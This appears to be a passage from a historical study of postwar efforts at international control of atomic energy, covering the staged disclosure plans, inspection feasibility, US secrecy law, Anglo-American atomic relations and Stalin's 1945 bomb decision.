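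The clause on stages came late. A footnote to the State Department's *United States Delegation Minutes, Third Formal Session* (1945) explains that the American paper of 18 December lacked its final paragraph, which the delegation circulated two days later. On 23 December Byrnes asked to include a statement on stages in the agreement, and Molotov replied that this was a new suggestion he would have to consider. The State Department's *United States Delegation Minutes of an Informal Meeting* (1945) shows that most of that day's argument was about the Security Council. Wu reports that the two sides then traded concessions, with Moscow accepting the stages mainly because the West accepted a close link between the commission and the Council.

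The two sides had not agreed on what the stages would contain. According to an American account of the conference in Papers Past's *Moscow Agreements*, the ministers did not discuss technical or scientific matters. The agreed text listed four tasks for the commission, beginning with scientific exchange and ending with safeguards, and TIME's *Safety in a Package* described these tasks as four stages. Anyone who read the list that way would have concluded that the United States had promised to share its science first and check on other countries last.

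### How the Acheson-Lilienthal report came to include stages

The first draft of the Acheson-Lilienthal report set no timetable, except that a survey of raw materials had to come first. The consultants drafting it thought it bad tactics to write distrust of other countries into the plan, and expected the stages to emerge from negotiation. According to Wu, Acheson's committee insisted on a new section about the stages. Bush pointed out that the United States was disbanding its army and relied on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept large forces, so control that took effect in a single step would leave the Soviets stronger. Groves wanted the stages spelled out as fully as possible, to show Americans where they would stand "if someone suddenly doublecrossed them". The consultants reluctantly wrote the section themselves because they feared that someone else would do it worse.

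*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* separated the steps that had to come in a fixed order from those that governments could arrange as they liked. The Authority had to begin with ore, because every later control depended on it. The report left the negotiators to decide when the United States would hand over its plants, stockpiles and bombs.

They were more specific about information. Acheson's committee, in its covering letter to Barnard and colleagues, described four points at which the United States would have to disclose some:

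1. During the UN talks, it would release enough science for other governments to judge the plan.
2. When the Authority came into existence, it would receive most of the remaining science.
3. When the Authority was ready to run factories, it would receive the production know-how.
4. When the Authority took over research on explosives, it would learn how to build a bomb.

The committee estimated that the disclosures at the first point could save a rival up to a year, if that rival had the industry, scientists and ore to build a bomb within five years. It doubted that any country other than Britain or Canada could build one that quickly. The consultants had checked these disclosures against a report by seven project scientists on which secrets the government could safely release. Much of the necessary information was already public, and the seven had recommended releasing the rest eventually,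 even without international control.

| Plan | What comes first | What comes later | When the American bombs go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush plan, November 1945 | All countries share basic science | All admit inspectors and exchange information on ore, plants and finally know-how | At the end |
| Truman-Attlee-King declaration, November 1945 | Countries that reciprocate share basic science, then all disclose their raw materials | The leaders share practical information once enforceable safeguards exist | No date; a UN commission is to make proposals |
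| Cohen-Pasvolsky draft, December 1945 | As in the Bush plan | As in the Bush plan, but stages may overlap | At the end |
| Acheson-Lilienthal report, March 1946 | The United States releases some science; all countries open their territory to an ore survey | The United States hands over further science, know-how and plants | No date; left to international negotiation, though the American government would decide when to stop making new ones |
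| Baruch Plan, June 1946 | The United States releases only what the talks require; after ratification, all countries open their territory to an ore survey | The United States hands over information and plants as each stage requires | When control works; the treaty would set the conditions |
| Gromyko Plan, June 1946 | The United States stops making bombs and destroys those it has within three months | Countries exchange science and work out controls | At the start |

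### Wallace's two cards

Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, attacked the order of steps in the American plan in a letter to Truman on 23 July 1946, which became public that September. He wrote that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play: the Americans did not know how far its atomic research had got or how much uranium and thorium it had. The United States held a stock of bombs, working factories, long-range bombers and bases around the world. Yet Wallace argued that it was asking the Soviets to show both cards immediately and would decide afterwards whether to go on with the game.

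Wallace asked how Americans would have reacted if the Soviet Union had held the monopoly on the bomb and made them the same offer. He thought they would have put forward a counterproposal for the record while working as hard as they could to build their own bomb. He wanted the United States to commit to disclosing information and destroying its bombs at a fixed time, or in return for specified actions by other countries.

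Baruch answered that Wallace had misread the plan, because the treaty would set out the stages and bind the United States to them. He had some basis for this, since the American memoranda said that the charter should specify both the order of the transition and the conditions for outlawing atomic weapons. The UNAEC majority later proposed that the commission should decide when each stage was complete, so the decision would not have belonged to Washington alone. But the Soviet Union was in a small minority on the commission and could not have expected much protection from this.

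Wallace also overlooked that the United States would have made the first disclosure, during the UN talks. Moscow probably valued that disclosure less than Washington did, because Soviet agents had already supplied much of the same science and more. Zaidi and Dafoe accept the main part of his objection. They describe the early ore survey as a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could have abandoned the process after the survey and lost little.

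The Soviet concessions were also harder to reverse. The consultants assured their readers that if the plan collapsed halfway, the United States would still have most of its plants on its own territory. But the Soviet Union could not have taken back what foreign geologists had learned about its mines.

As the talks went on, the American negotiators became no more definite about when the United States would give up its bombs. In July Truman told Baruch that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm. In October Baruch asked publicly why America alone should disarm as a gesture of good will. The majority's formula was that the bombs should be given up when the safeguards then in operation made every country secure, which was a reasonable principle but offered no way to set a date or a test.

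In 1947 the delegates could not agree on a definition of "destruction". A Soviet amendment called for the "destruction" of atomic weapons, while the UNAEC's report had proposed their "disposal", which meant dismantling the bombs and using the fissile material peacefully. The American delegate said that the real issue was control of this material, since anyone who kept it could make new bombs. The Soviet delegate agreed that the material itself should not be destroyed, but refused to discuss its control separately from the destruction of the weapons.

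### The commitment problem

Wallace was describing what political scientists now call a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side cannot bind itself to keep its promise once the other has acted. A simple calculation shows when the country that is behind should accept that risk.

Suppose the laggard gains V if the leader keeps the deal, and loses L if the leader quits after seeing its secrets. If it refuses the deal and arms, it gets A. Let p be the chance, in the laggard's judgement, that the leader will keep its word. Joining is then worth pV − (1 − p)L on average, and the laggard joins only if this is at least A. Rearranged, the condition is:

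p ≥ (A + L) / (V + L)

The numbers below are illustrative. Nobody can measure what Stalin thought a treaty or a bomb was worth.

| Situation | V | A | L | Chance of the deal being kept that the laggard needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large disclosure at the start | 10 | 4 | 6 | 0.625 |
| Smaller steps | 10 | 4 | 1.5 | 0.48 |
| Rival's bomb nearly finished | 10 | 8 | 6 | 0.875 |
| Rival's bomb nearly finished, with smaller steps | 10 | 8 | 1.5 | 0.83 |

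Smaller steps help because they reduce what the laggard can lose before it finds out whether the leader is sincere. In the first two rows, they lower the required odds of sincerity from better than three-to-two to slightly less than even. But even if L fell to zero, the laggard would still need the chance of sincerity to be at least A/V, which is 0.4 in the upper half of the table and 0.8 in the lower half. When the rival's own programme is nearly finished, arming is worth almost as much as the deal, and smaller steps barely change the decision. If A exceeds V, the required chance is greater than one, so smaller steps cannot make the deal acceptable.

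The leader has to make the same calculation. The United States stood to lose heavily if it gave up its bombs and the Soviet Union secretly built some. Even if the Soviet Union built none, the United States would have faced the larger Soviet army without the bomb, which worried Bush. Baruch's order of steps kept the potential American loss small and the Soviet one large, and Gromyko's order did the reverse. A workable timetable had to keep both countries' potential losses tolerable at every step.

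The bars that Bush and Groves suggested came closer to this than anything the two governments proposed in 1946. The Soviet Union would have faced less danger of sudden attack during the talks, and the United States could have resumed making bombs if the talks failed. The negotiators could have paired such a measure with an ore survey that covered one region at a time or started in the Congo, Canada and Colorado.

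Some concessions are harder to make in stages, however. A country can disclose its uranium deposits one by one, but the first inspector to enter a secret reactor learns that the country has a bomb programme. Giving up the last American bomb raised a similar difficulty, since from that day the United States would rely entirely on the system to warn it of cheating.

### What inspectors could and could not have found

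In the calculation, p is a matter of trust, but inspection can raise it by making cheating harder to hide. The scientists on the UN Atomic Energy Commission's technical committee had found no technical reason to think effective control was impossible, but they did not say what it would require. A second committee worked that out during the autumn, and the Commission included the findings in its report of 31 December 1946.

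It relied mainly on comparing what entered a plant with what left. This worked well for ore and ordinary uranium. At some refineries, good managers could account for the material to within about 1% over a year, and inspectors could do the same if they had the right to shut the plant and clean it out. A cheat would also have needed to steal many tons, because natural uranium contains so little uranium-235. At a refinery handling 1,000 tons a year, a 1% error could hide the theft of ten tons, containing about 70 kilograms of uranium-235, but the thief would still have needed an enrichment plant to extract it.

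The method was not reliable for enrichment plants, reactors, or the plants that extracted plutonium from them, because a small error could hide material that was almost ready for a bomb. The UNAEC therefore concluded that the international agency had to appoint the managers of enrichment and extraction plants, and of some reactors.

| Activity | How to prevent diversion from a declared plant | How hard a hidden one would be to find |
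|---|---|---|
| Mining and milling | Inspection | Easier, because of distinctive features |
| Refining uranium or thorium | Inspection, with a right to shut the plant | Harder than other plants |
| Enriching uranium | Management by the agency | Easier, because of distinctive features |
| Running reactors | Licensing, inspection, supervision or management, depending on the reactor | Easier, because of distinctive features |
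| Extracting plutonium | Management by the agency, except at small research reactors | Easier, because of distinctive features |
| Assembling bombs | No unauthorised stocks of fissile material | Almost impossible |

These findings support part of the consultants' case for international ownership and weaken another. The UNAEC agreed that the most dangerous plants could not safely be left to national managers, even under inspection. But it thought inspection would be enough for declared mines, and that the agency did not have to own the mines or the ore in the ground. On 19 December Gromyko forwarded the draft conclusions, including the finding that control was feasible, in a telegram published by the Wilson Center (1946).

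Hidden plants were the hardest problem politically. To find them, the agency would need wide freedom of movement, including the right to survey countries from the ground and the air. The UNAEC recommended that the agency's staff have "unimpeded rights of ingress, egress, and access" throughout every member's territory.

In its second report, in September 1947, the UNAEC tried to limit these powers. Wu counts 21 proposals on inspections and surveys, six of them about secret activities. For some searches the agency would need the country's consent or a warrant, which a national or international court would issue if there was good reason for suspicion. These protections were sensible for a factory owner but did much less for a government that did not want foreigners to see its territory at all, since the agency could still visit "any accessible place".

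### When inspection itself is a danger

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain this difficulty in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Arms races are expensive, so rivals should often prefer to agree on limits. An agreement needs enough monitoring to show that neither side is cheating, but the same monitoring can reveal where a country is weak or where its forces are, and so help the other side attack or coerce it. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off. A deal is possible only if some level of monitoring would catch cheating without endangering the country being monitored. They argue that often no such level exists, and find evidence for this in the great powers' rivalry between the world wars, the Cold War, and Iraq's dealings with inspectors after 1991.

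The trade-off was unusually severe in 1946. The United States had atomic bombs and long-range bombers but poor information about what to bomb. Much of the Soviet Union's industry had moved east during the war, and American air planners relied heavily on old maps and photographs captured from the Germans. An aerial survey for uranium could have given them much of the information they lacked. American staff officers expected the Acheson-Lilienthal plan to expose every secret military installation, which would have given Soviet officers a reason to refuse it.

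Inspection under the same rules would have exposed the Soviet Union far more than the United States. American cities and factories were already on published maps, and the Soviet Union had neither an atomic bomb nor a bomber force that could seriously threaten them.

The Soviet refusal in the UNAEC is consistent with Coe and Vaynman's theory but does not prove it, because Stalin's government had other reasons to keep inspectors out. It was secretly building a bomb, which it would have wanted to hide even if inspectors posed no military risk. It also had much to hide from its own people and from foreigners, including its labour camps. According to the theory, though, even a Soviet government with no bomb programme would have had a serious reason to object.

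### The Soviet inspection offer of June 1947

On 11 June 1947 Gromyko gave the UNAEC a more detailed Soviet plan for control. An international commission would periodically inspect mines and plants that produced atomic materials. It would check their accounts and stocks, study how they operated, and recommend rules for them. If it suspected a violation of the ban on weapons, it could carry out a special investigation. Governments would keep their own plants, and the ban would still come first, in a separate convention.

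This was a real advance on the Gromyko Plan of the previous June, which had left inspection to a committee. The majority of the UNAEC still decided it was not an adequate basis for effective control. Wu lists their objections. The Soviets would accept periodic inspections but no inspectors stationed permanently in a country. The Americans thought the scheme was "concerned chiefly with bookkeeping and reports", and the majority complained that it "virtually ignored" secret plants.

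The last complaint was a little unfair, since the special investigations could in principle have covered secret plants. But inspectors who saw only declared sites would have struggled to find grounds for suspecting any others. Periodic visits were also poorly suited to enrichment and plutonium plants, where the UNAEC had found that even good accounting could not rule out a dangerous loss of material.

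Gromyko had offered a level of inspection that was fairly safe for the Soviet Union but revealed too little to satisfy the United States. The majority plan would have revealed enough, but at too great a risk to the Soviet Union. The two sides could have explored a compromise, such as permanent inspectors at a few declared enrichment plants and limits on flights over the rest of the country. The international safeguards that most countries accepted from the 1970s, with periodic inspection of declared plants under national ownership, resemble Gromyko's offer more than Baruch's. Their task was easier, however, because they applied mainly to countries without nuclear weapons and did not require a nuclear power to give up its own.

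### Soviet openness from 1986 to 1989

For decades, Moscow continued to treat inspection as a form of spying. In July 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange plans of their military installations and photograph each other's territory from the air. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet party leader, dismissed this as espionage. The American-Soviet arms agreements of 1972 involved no inspectors. To verify compliance, each side relied on satellites and other equipment that it operated from outside the other's territory.

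This changed quickly under Mikhail Gorbachev. In July 1986 the Soviet Academy of Sciences let American seismologists working with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, set up instruments near the main Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan. That September, in an agreement negotiated in Stockholm, the Soviet Union accepted short-notice inspections of its military exercises. Each of the 35 participating countries had to accept up to three inspections a year.

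The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of December 1987 went much further. The two countries agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, 2,692 in total, and each had the right to watch the other do it. They exchanged lists of sites, inspected the sites in person, and could at first make up to twenty short-notice visits a year. American inspectors lived outside the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk, east of Moscow, and monitored what came out, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Soviet negotiators had refused this kind of permanent presence in 1947.

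In a test in the Black Sea in July 1989, Soviet officials allowed American scientists to hold a radiation detector against a missile launcher on the cruiser *Slava*, and the scientists were able to identify the warhead inside.

Three things had changed since 1946. The Soviet Union now had thousands of nuclear weapons, many of them on submarines and mobile launchers, so an enemy could not disarm it by learning where its bases were. American satellites had been photographing the country since 1960, so inspectors revealed less that was new. And the treaty covered weapons that both countries had, and each country inspected the other. In the model, a broken deal would have harmed Moscow much less than in 1946, and another few hundred missiles were worth little to a country that already had so many.

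These changes made inspection safer, but they do not fully explain the timing. The Soviet Union had had a secure nuclear force and been watched by American satellites since the 1960s, yet Leonid Brezhnev's government kept inspectors out of its missile bases and factories. Gorbachev wanted to reduce the burden of military spending and improve relations with the West, and he had seen from the Chernobyl reactor accident of April 1986 how much harm secrecy could do at home. A leader with his aims might have accepted inspection somewhat earlier, but it is hard to see how he could have accepted it in 1946, when the United States had the only bombs and knew of few Soviet targets.

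The Americans also discovered they had secrets to protect. In the spring of 1987 they proposed inspections of suspected missile sites anywhere and at any time. When the Soviets showed they were willing to accept this, American intelligence agencies and defence contractors began to consider what Soviet inspectors might see in American plants. The United States withdrew the proposal that August.

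## Secrecy and domestic politics in the United States

Domestic politics limited what American negotiators could promise in 1946. A treaty needed the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, Congress was writing a law on who could see atomic information, and most voters thought the United States had a secret that it should keep.

### Was there an atomic secret?

Many of the scientists who built the bomb insisted that it rested on no secret. In *Publication of the "Smyth Report"*, the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth later listed what scientists around the world knew before the American project began in 1940. They knew the physics of the chain reaction and how each method of enrichment would work in principle, and they expected plutonium to form and to be fissile. They did not know whether this knowledge would yield a practical weapon until Hiroshima showed that it would. Smyth concluded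 that any large industrial country with good scientists and engineers could eventually make an atomic bomb.

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published the *Smyth Report* (Smyth, 1945), its official account of the atomic bomb project. The report explained the physics and described the main ways of enriching uranium and making plutonium. Officials who wanted an informed public supported publication. Those responsible for secrecy also supported it, because they thought too many people knew about the project for complete silence to last, and an official account would set limits on what others could disclose. *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (2012) summarizes the message to insiders as a warning that anyone who revealed even slightly more than the report did could go to prison.

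Smyth's book left out many details needed to build a bomb. It did not describe the porous barriers in the diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, or mention that xenon, a gas that builds up in a running reactor, absorbs so many neutrons that it had nearly stopped plutonium production at Hanford. Graham (2025), in *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup*, calls the book misleading because it credited the bomb to physicists and largely passed over the chemists, metallurgists and engineers. In a published reply, Frank von Hippel says that the book was accurate, and that other countries found it useful but had to fill in the details themselves.

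Outsiders could fill in some of them. After reading the Smyth Report, a group of physicists at the University of Pennsylvania who had not worked on the bomb wrote a book on the physics behind it. Mark Goodman, whose father was one of them, recalls in another reply to Graham that security concerns delayed the book from 1946 to 1948. The group also agreed to drop a discussion of implosion, the method of squeezing plutonium used in the Nagasaki bomb.

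The scientists were right that no single fact kept other countries from building a bomb. But many engineering details remained secret, and they could have helped another country build one sooner. In public debate, people used "secret" to mean both the physics and the engineering details, so an offer to share physics sounded like an offer to hand over the bomb.

### What the polls asked

Jackson (1946), in *The Quarter's Polls*, collected the results that the main American polling organisations released in the last three months of 1945.

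| Pollster and release date | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 27 October | Should the UN Security Council control "the secret of making atomic bombs", or should the United States "keep this secret to itself"? | United Nations 17%; United States 71%; no opinion 12% |
| Gallup, 27 October | Can the United States keep the secret, or will other nations develop bombs? | Can keep it 22%; others will develop bombs 65%; no opinion 13% |
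| National Opinion Research Center, 24 November | Should the country rely more on making better bombs than anyone else, or on a world organisation to stop every country from using them? | Better bombs 43%; world organisation 48%; undecided 9% |
| *Fortune*, 30 November | How soon will another country develop a bomb without American help? | Five years or less 65.6%; longer 11.7%; never 4.5%; don't know 18.2% |
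| National Opinion Research Center, 1 December | Which would work better: a UN ban on all atomic bombs, enforced by "a world-wide FBI or detective system", or a world police force with bombs of its own while countries remain free to develop theirs? | Ban 54%; police force 31%; undecided 15% |

In its first question, Gallup told people that there was a secret and asked whether to give it up, and they refused by four to one. When the National Opinion Research Center asked how to make the country safe, almost half chose the world organisation. Zaidi and Dafoe cite another poll from that October in which 67% wanted the major powers to agree never to use atomic bombs in war. Americans were therefore much less hostile to international control than Gallup's 71% suggests, as long as it was not described as giving something away.

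Eberhart (1947) reported on long interviews conducted in June and August 1946, as the UN talks were beginning. A third of those interviewed could not explain, even in general terms, what the United Nations was for. The rest overwhelmingly opposed letting it control the bomb. Most of them took the proposal to mean giving the secret to foreign countries, although many had just said that other countries would soon have the bomb anyway. They also reasoned that the American monopoly kept the whole world safe because the United States had no wish to attack anyone, and very few considered how the monopoly might look from abroad.

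Few voters cared much about control of the atomic bomb. When Gallup asked in October 1945 about the most important problem of the coming year, 42% named jobs and 2% named control of the bomb. A senator who voted for international control could expect little credit, and an opponent could accuse him of giving away the secret.

### Civilian or military control

Congress also had to decide who would run the atomic plants in peacetime. In October 1945 the War Department backed the May-Johnson bill, which would have created a part-time commission and a powerful administrator. The administrator and his deputy could both be members of the armed forces, and critics feared that the two men would dominate the commissioners.

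Scientists from the wartime laboratories formed associations and went to Washington to oppose the bill. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes how the dispute turned them into political activists. Support for the bill faded, Truman withdrew his support, and on 20 December McMahon introduced a substitute that put full-time civilian commissioners in charge. According to Atomic Archive, Groves objected to the substitute's weak security provisions, the small role it gave the military, and civilian custody of the bombs.

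Many of these scientists had entered politics because they feared an arms race, and they saw civilian control at home and international control as parts of the same cause. But they could lobby Congress on the domestic bill immediately, whereas international control depended on Moscow and on plans that a few officials were writing in private. The movement therefore spent much of its effort between January and July 1946 on the McMahon bill, while Acheson's committee and then Baruch settled the American position on international control.

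The scientists won the argument for civilian control but not the one against secrecy. After five months of debate in McMahon's committee, TIME's *The Congress* reported that the senators all agreed the country should keep the secret but were arguing about whether civilians or soldiers should guard it.

### The Canadian spy case

In September 1945 Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected with documents that exposed a spy ring. The governments involved kept the case secret until February 1946, when the columnist Drew Pearson revealed it on the radio and Canadian police began making arrests. One of the spies was Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked on the joint atomic project in Montreal.

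American readers learned from a press report that month, *Canada espionage case* (1946), that officials in Ottawa denied the leaks involved atomic information, while Pearson insisted that they did. Unnamed Army sources warned that secrets were "constantly slipping out" and that no adequate law protected them, in effect arguing for a stricter bill. Zaidi and Dafoe write that Groves may have been a confidential source for the first stories, although other suspects include the FBI and the Justice Department. Groves later played down the importance of the spying.

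The news broke while McMahon's committee was revising his bill and Lilienthal's consultants were writing their plan. Zaidi and Dafoe find that it greatly reduced support for both civilian and international control. Even scientists grew more cautious, as rumours spread that the House Un-American Activities Committee, which investigated alleged disloyalty, would look into the staff at Oak Ridge.

Truman signed the McMahon Act on 1 August 1946. It created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, but its section on information was much stricter than McMahon's first draft. Any information about making bombs, fissile material or atomic power became "restricted data" unless the commissioners released it, and anyone who passed it on with intent to harm the country could be sentenced to death. One of the Act's stated purposes was to share industrial information "on a reciprocal basis" once enforceable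 safeguards existed (Atomic Archive, *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, 1946). Truman, Attlee and King had set the same condition in their declaration of November 1945, but under the Act Congress would decide when it was met.

The parties never divided neatly over international control. Arthur Vandenberg, the leading Republican on foreign policy, supported the UN talks, but he had protested to Truman when the Moscow agreement of December 1945 seemed to put disclosure ahead of safeguards. The government then had to announce that safeguards would apply at every stage.

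Partisanship grew after the Republicans won both houses of Congress in November 1946. Truman had nominated Lilienthal to chair the new Commission. Kenneth McKellar, a Democrat with an old grudge against Lilienthal, tried to link him to communism, and the Republican leader Robert Taft called him soft on it, but Vandenberg defended him. The Senate confirmed him in April 1947 by 50 votes to 31, with most of the opposition coming from Republicans. *Atomic Shield*, the official history by Hewlett and Duncan (1972), records that a year later Louis Ridenour, a scientist who had campaigned for the McMahon bill, complained that the Commission avoided anything "unpalatable to ultraconservative members of the Congress".

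### The promises to Britain

Sharing with Britain should have been much easier than sharing with the Soviet Union. British scientists had been among the first to study the bomb, and many had joined the American project. The Quebec Agreement of August 1943 provided for full exchange between scientists working on the same problems, but left information about large plants to be shared case by case. Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* reproduces the text, in which Britain also let the American president set the terms on which the United States would share any postwar industrial advantages, because the United States was carrying most of the expense. At Hyde Park a year later, Roosevelt promised Churchill that full collaboration would continue after the war.

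On 16 November 1945, the day after their joint declaration on international control, Truman, Attlee and King signed a further promise of "full and effective cooperation". The State Department official R. Gordon Arneson describes how it failed in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*. The Combined Policy Committee drafted an agreement to replace the Quebec Agreement, but the committee's American members pointed out that the UN Charter might require them to register the new agreement with the United Nations. They feared that publishing it would damage the talks on international control. The British suggested recording the terms in the committee's minutes instead, but the Americans replied that this would not solve the problem. The Americans also disliked helping to build plutonium reactors in a country so exposed to attack.

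The committee deadlocked on 15 April 1946. The next day Attlee wrote to Truman that the promise must mean full exchange of information and a fair division of material. Truman replied, in a letter he quotes in *Control of Atomic Weapons*, an instalment of his memoirs, that nobody had told him the memorandum would oblige the United States to help build a plant, and that if anyone had, "I would not have signed". He did not want people to say that he had called for international control one day and agreed to equip Britain with an atomic plant the next.

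Attlee also asked King to back his interpretation. The Canadians replied only that they had always kept the Americans fully informed of Canada's work. In *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman* (1946), Acheson took this as an evasion. In June Attlee tried again, writing to Truman that Britain had concentrated on radar and jet engines during the war because it believed the Americans would share what they learned about the bomb. He saw no reason to stop pooling information before a wider system existed, especially as Washington was still willing to pool uranium ore. Truman did not answer at once because he was waiting for Congress.

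Truman had refused Attlee more than three months before he signed the McMahon Act, which is usually blamed for the cut-off. Roitto (2015) argues that the Americans were reluctant to continue cooperating and seem to have used the bomb to strengthen their position against Britain as well. The Act turned this reluctance into law, so Truman could no longer change his mind without going back to Congress.

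### Britain's own bomb

Britain went ahead alone, and by the spring of 1946 it was setting up a research establishment at Harwell, near Oxford. *Minutes of Meeting of Prime Ministers*, published by the Australian foreign ministry, shows that Attlee was already sceptical about control by international inspectors. In January 1947 he and a few other ministers secretly decided to build a bomb, and Britain tested it off the Australian coast on 3 October 1952.

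In the meantime, Britain's best bargaining chip was uranium ore. Under an arrangement of July 1946, the two countries split new supplies equally, so Britain accumulated uranium it could not yet use while the American plants ran short. Arneson lists obtaining that stock among the American aims when talks reopened in late 1947. The talks led to the modus vivendi of January 1948, a working arrangement that gave the United States most of the ore and allowed exchange of information in nine fields. It also ended the Quebec Agreement, including Britain's right to be consulted before the United States used a bomb.

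In 1949 the American and British governments discussed a much closer atomic partnership. In February 1950, British police arrested Klaus Fuchs after he confessed to spying for the Soviet Union. Fuchs, a German-born physicist, had worked at Los Alamos and was leading theoretical physics at Harwell when he was arrested. The UN talks on international control were already suspended, so the case mainly damaged Britain's hopes of American help, and the partnership talks collapsed.

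| Date | Promise or law | Role of Congress | What Britain could expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1943 | Quebec Agreement | None | Exchange of science; plant information case by case |
| September 1944 | Hyde Park agreement | None | Full collaboration after the war |
| November 1945 | Truman-Attlee-King memorandum | None | "Full and effective cooperation" |
| August 1946 | McMahon Act | Passed it | No restricted data |
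| January 1948 | Modus vivendi | Consulted through its atomic energy committee | Exchange in nine fields, within American law |
| October 1951 | First amendment on sharing | Passed it | Some restricted data, case by case, but no weapon designs |
| July 1958 | Further amendment and a defence agreement | Passed the amendment and reviewed the agreement | Exchange of weapon designs |

U.S. Congress's *Public Law 235* (1951) allowed the Commission to give certain restricted data to other nations if the president approved and the congressional committee had been informed. The Soviet launch of the first satellite in October 1957 made Washington more eager for scientific help. The 1958 amendment went much further than the 1951 law and reopened the exchange of weapon designs, but only with allies that had already made substantial progress on their own. Only Britain, which had tested a hydrogen bomb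 in 1957, qualified.

### Promises that Congress had not approved

Roosevelt and Truman made their promises to Britain in secret and on their own authority, so most of the members of Congress who passed the McMahon Act had never heard of the Quebec Agreement. In 1952 Churchill showed it to McMahon. According to the encyclopedia article *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, McMahon told him that there would have been no McMahon Act if the senators had seen the agreement.

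He may have overestimated his colleagues' willingness to accept the agreement. When Vandenberg learned of it in 1947, he was appalled that it gave Britain a say over the use of American bombs. If Truman had disclosed it in the spring of 1946, when a British physicist was under arrest for spying, the senators might well have repudiated it.

A treaty with the Soviet Union would have been more binding than the promises to Britain, because under the McMahon Act a later treaty approved by the Senate, or an agreement approved by Congress, would override the restrictions on information. The Baruch Plan would have gone to the Senate, so it could have bound the United States. The private understanding with Stalin that Bohr and Stimson wanted could have been quicker and more candid than talks at the United Nations, but any American promise under it to exchange industrial information would have lasted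 only until Congress objected.

American domestic politics affected how likely the lagging country thought it was that the leader would keep its word. Soviet leaders had to judge whether Truman was sincere, whether the Senate would ratify his treaty, and whether a later Congress would stand by it. They were well informed about how Britain was faring, because Donald Maclean, a Soviet agent in the British embassy in Washington, worked on atomic affairs there from 1947.

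### The case for keeping secrets

Defenders of secrecy can point to Fuchs. He and Ted Hall, another physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union the design of the Nagasaki bomb. In his reply to Graham, von Hippel writes that the Soviet designers feared execution if their first test failed, and so tested the American design before their own. If stolen information helped them this much, giving them the rest would presumably have helped them more.

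Smyth thought it impossible to measure how much spying or published information had contributed. He thought both probably mattered less than the basic principles and the certainty that a bomb would work. By 1962 he did not think it very important whether continued secrecy might have delayed other countries by "even a year or two". He had an interest in this conclusion, because critics had said his own report revealed too much. But he could point out that the Soviet Union developed the hydrogen bomb quickly, although the United States never published any official information about it.

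The objection is a good reason to protect bomb designs and plant details, which the American plans of 1946 would have withheld until a late stage. It is a much weaker defence of the McMahon Act. Fuchs and Hall had given the design of the Nagasaki bomb to the Soviet Union in 1945, a year before the Act. The Act then kept weapon information from Britain for twelve years, including from British scientists who had helped to develop that bomb.

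According to TIME's *International*, Walter Lippmann thought that the faster and more fully atomic information spread, the easier it would be to follow other countries' progress. This would have worked only if other countries published too, and Stalin's government was unlikely to.

Because of secrecy, American officials also misjudged their own position. Zaidi and Dafoe trace Truman's belief in a long monopoly to Groves, whose forecasts few people challenged because they assumed he knew more than they did. In January 1946 military planners, who did not know the size of the stockpile, drew up an attack on 17 Soviet cities that called for 98 bombs and another 98 in reserve. The stockpile at the end of that year was about seven bombs according to Zaidi and Dafoe, and nine according to the Department of Energy. Officials who overestimated both the size of the arsenal and the length of the American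 lead had little reason to offer Moscow better terms.

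## The Soviet decision to build a bomb, and whether any plan could have worked

Better American terms would have mattered only if Stalin was prepared to do without a bomb of his own. The Soviet documents on that question stayed secret until the late 1980s and are still incomplete. The available ones show that he knew a great deal about the American project and, two weeks after Hiroshima, ordered his country to match it. They also suggest that he used the UN talks mainly to limit what the United States could gain from its monopoly.

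### What Stalin knew

Soviet physicists put atomic research aside after Germany invaded in June 1941, but Soviet spies kept collecting intelligence. *The Nuclear Age* (Bischof, 2010) reviews a 2008 book by the historians Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko on the bomb's part in starting the Cold War. Using Russian and American sources, they found that Donald Maclean was reporting on Britain's interest in a bomb as early as 1941, and also sent technical data on separating isotopes. In 1943, as the Red Army began to win, Stalin expanded the project, and the physicist Igor Kurchatov became its scientific director.

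Kurchatov's deputy later wrote a biography that emphasized Kurchatov's intuition about which methods to try. David Holloway, who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb*, gives a simpler explanation in the bulletin of the Cold War International History Project (1994). Kurchatov's own reports show that he was reading detailed intelligence about the American work. He and Yulii Khariton, who led the design work, based the first Soviet bomb on a description from Klaus Fuchs.

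Moscow also learned from what the Americans published. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the Soviet secret police had the Smyth Report translated and printed in 30,000 copies. The first edition mentioned unexpected trouble with the Hanford reactors, and Groves had the passage cut from the second, which circulated more widely. Soviet readers compared the two editions and noticed the cut. In October 1945 the Soviet news agency TASS sent home a digest of the American debate, in which the astronomer Harlow Shapley told members of Congress that the Soviet Union already knew the technical and theoretical secrets of the bomb.

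An offer to share basic science was worth little to Stalin by the time anyone made one. His project was short of uranium and industrial experience. In early 1946 it was still struggling to build an experimental reactor and to separate uranium on a large scale. The Americans could have helped with both, but every American plan withheld production know-how until a late stage.

### The decree of August 1945

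On 20 August 1945 Stalin signed an edict of the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945), the small wartime cabinet he chaired. The edict put all atomic work under a Special Committee of nine men, led by Lavrentii Beria, who had run the secret police. Its members included Kurchatov and Peter Kapitza, the physicist who had invited Bohr to the Soviet Union. The Special Committee was to build the industry, develop the bomb and find uranium, including deposits in Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia.

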